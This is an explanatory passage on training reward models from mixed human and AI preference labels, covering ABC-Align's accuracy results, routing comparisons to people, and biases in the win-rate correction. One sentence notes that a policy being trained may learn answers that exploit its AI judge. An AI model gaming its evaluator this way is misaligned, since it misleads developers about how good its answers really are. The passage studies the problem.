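Frankel and colleagues trained reward models on Skywork's preference data, treating the dataset's own labels as human labels. With these labels on 1% of pairs and a simulated AI labeller that was wrong at random 20% of the time, ABC-Align correctly predicted 77% of held-out labels, compared with 70% for an unbiased correction and 64% for training on the human labels alone. With direct preference optimization and human labels on 5% of pairs, the figures were 72%, 69% and 64%, in the same order. ABC-Align also scored 1.5 to 2 points higher than the unbiased correction in reinforcement learning on school mathematics, where an automatic check of the answers replaced human labels.

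Most of these tests also used random errors, but one experiment used real reward models as the AI labeller, with true labels on 5% of pairs. The last four columns give accuracy on held-out labels.

| AI labeller | Agreement with true labels | True labels only | Uncorrected mix | Unbiased correction | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
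| GPT-2 Large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained scorer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

The bottom row is odd because an untrained scorer's labels carry no information about preferences, yet adding them improved accuracy by five points. Frankel and colleagues say that the method falls back towards the true labels when the AI labeller is bad, but that would explain a score of 66%, not 71%. Perhaps the mixed gradient also keeps the reward model from overfitting a small sample. If so, part of the gain in the other rows doesn't depend on the content of the AI labels. Neither Frankel and colleagues nor Xia and colleagues had people compare the finished policies' answers, so the evidence for debiased training still comes from simulations and AI judges.

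### Sending the right comparisons to people

A developer can use human labels only where they add most, instead of correcting AI labels afterward. Researchers call this routing. In *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), Miranda, Wang and colleagues built a router from MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 comparisons with both human and AI labels. They trained reward models on many mixtures of the two kinds of label and tested each model on RewardBench. They then used the results to fit a model that predicts a mixture's performance from the features of the pairs that people label. The router picks the mixture with the highest predicted performance.

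The chosen mixtures gave better reward models than all-human or all-AI labels. Human labels helped most on prompts of moderate complexity or with moderate safety concerns, perhaps because AI labels are good enough on easy prompts and people struggle with the hardest ones too. But the router learns to do well on RewardBench, where the shorter answer is more often the correct one. Building it also took a large dataset with both human and AI labels.

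Routing also interferes with the win-rate correction, which needs a random sample. Suppose the AI labels overstate A's win rate by 20 points on the hardest fifth of pairs and by 2.5 points on the rest, or six points overall. If people label 250 hard pairs and 250 easy ones, the average overstatement in that sample is about 11 points, and subtracting 11 instead of six puts A's win rate at 51% rather than the correct 56%. The developer can fix this by weighting each group by its share of all pairs. This works only if people label some pairs from every group, because the bias in an unlabeled group is unknown.

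### What the human sample has to represent

A random sample of last month's comparisons measures the AI judge's bias only for that month. As a policy trains, it may learn to write answers that exploit the judge, which would widen the gap between AI and human labels while the correction stays the same. The gap can also differ between models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) found that applying one shared calibration to different models substantially exaggerated the difference between them on engineering questions when Mistral Large was the judge. With another judge, the uncorrected difference was accurate only because the errors on the models happened to cancel.

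Who provides the human labels matters as much as which pairs they label. If all 500 labels come from one social group, the correction moves the estimate towards that group's preferences, and no statistic in the formula will show it.

The correction also assumes the human labels are right. Suppose readers with time to check every claim would prefer A in 61% of comparisons, but the people who gave the 500 quick labels preferred it in only 54% because its answers were less flattering. The AI's estimate of 62% was then nearly right, and the correction changed it to 55%. More labels of the same kind would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure.

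Better labels would help, and they are affordable for a small sample. At the pay and pace of the *PRIMEAPE* annotators, each pair would cost about $5 to label. At that rate, 500 careful labels would cost $2,500, compared with $100,000 for all 20,000 comparisons.
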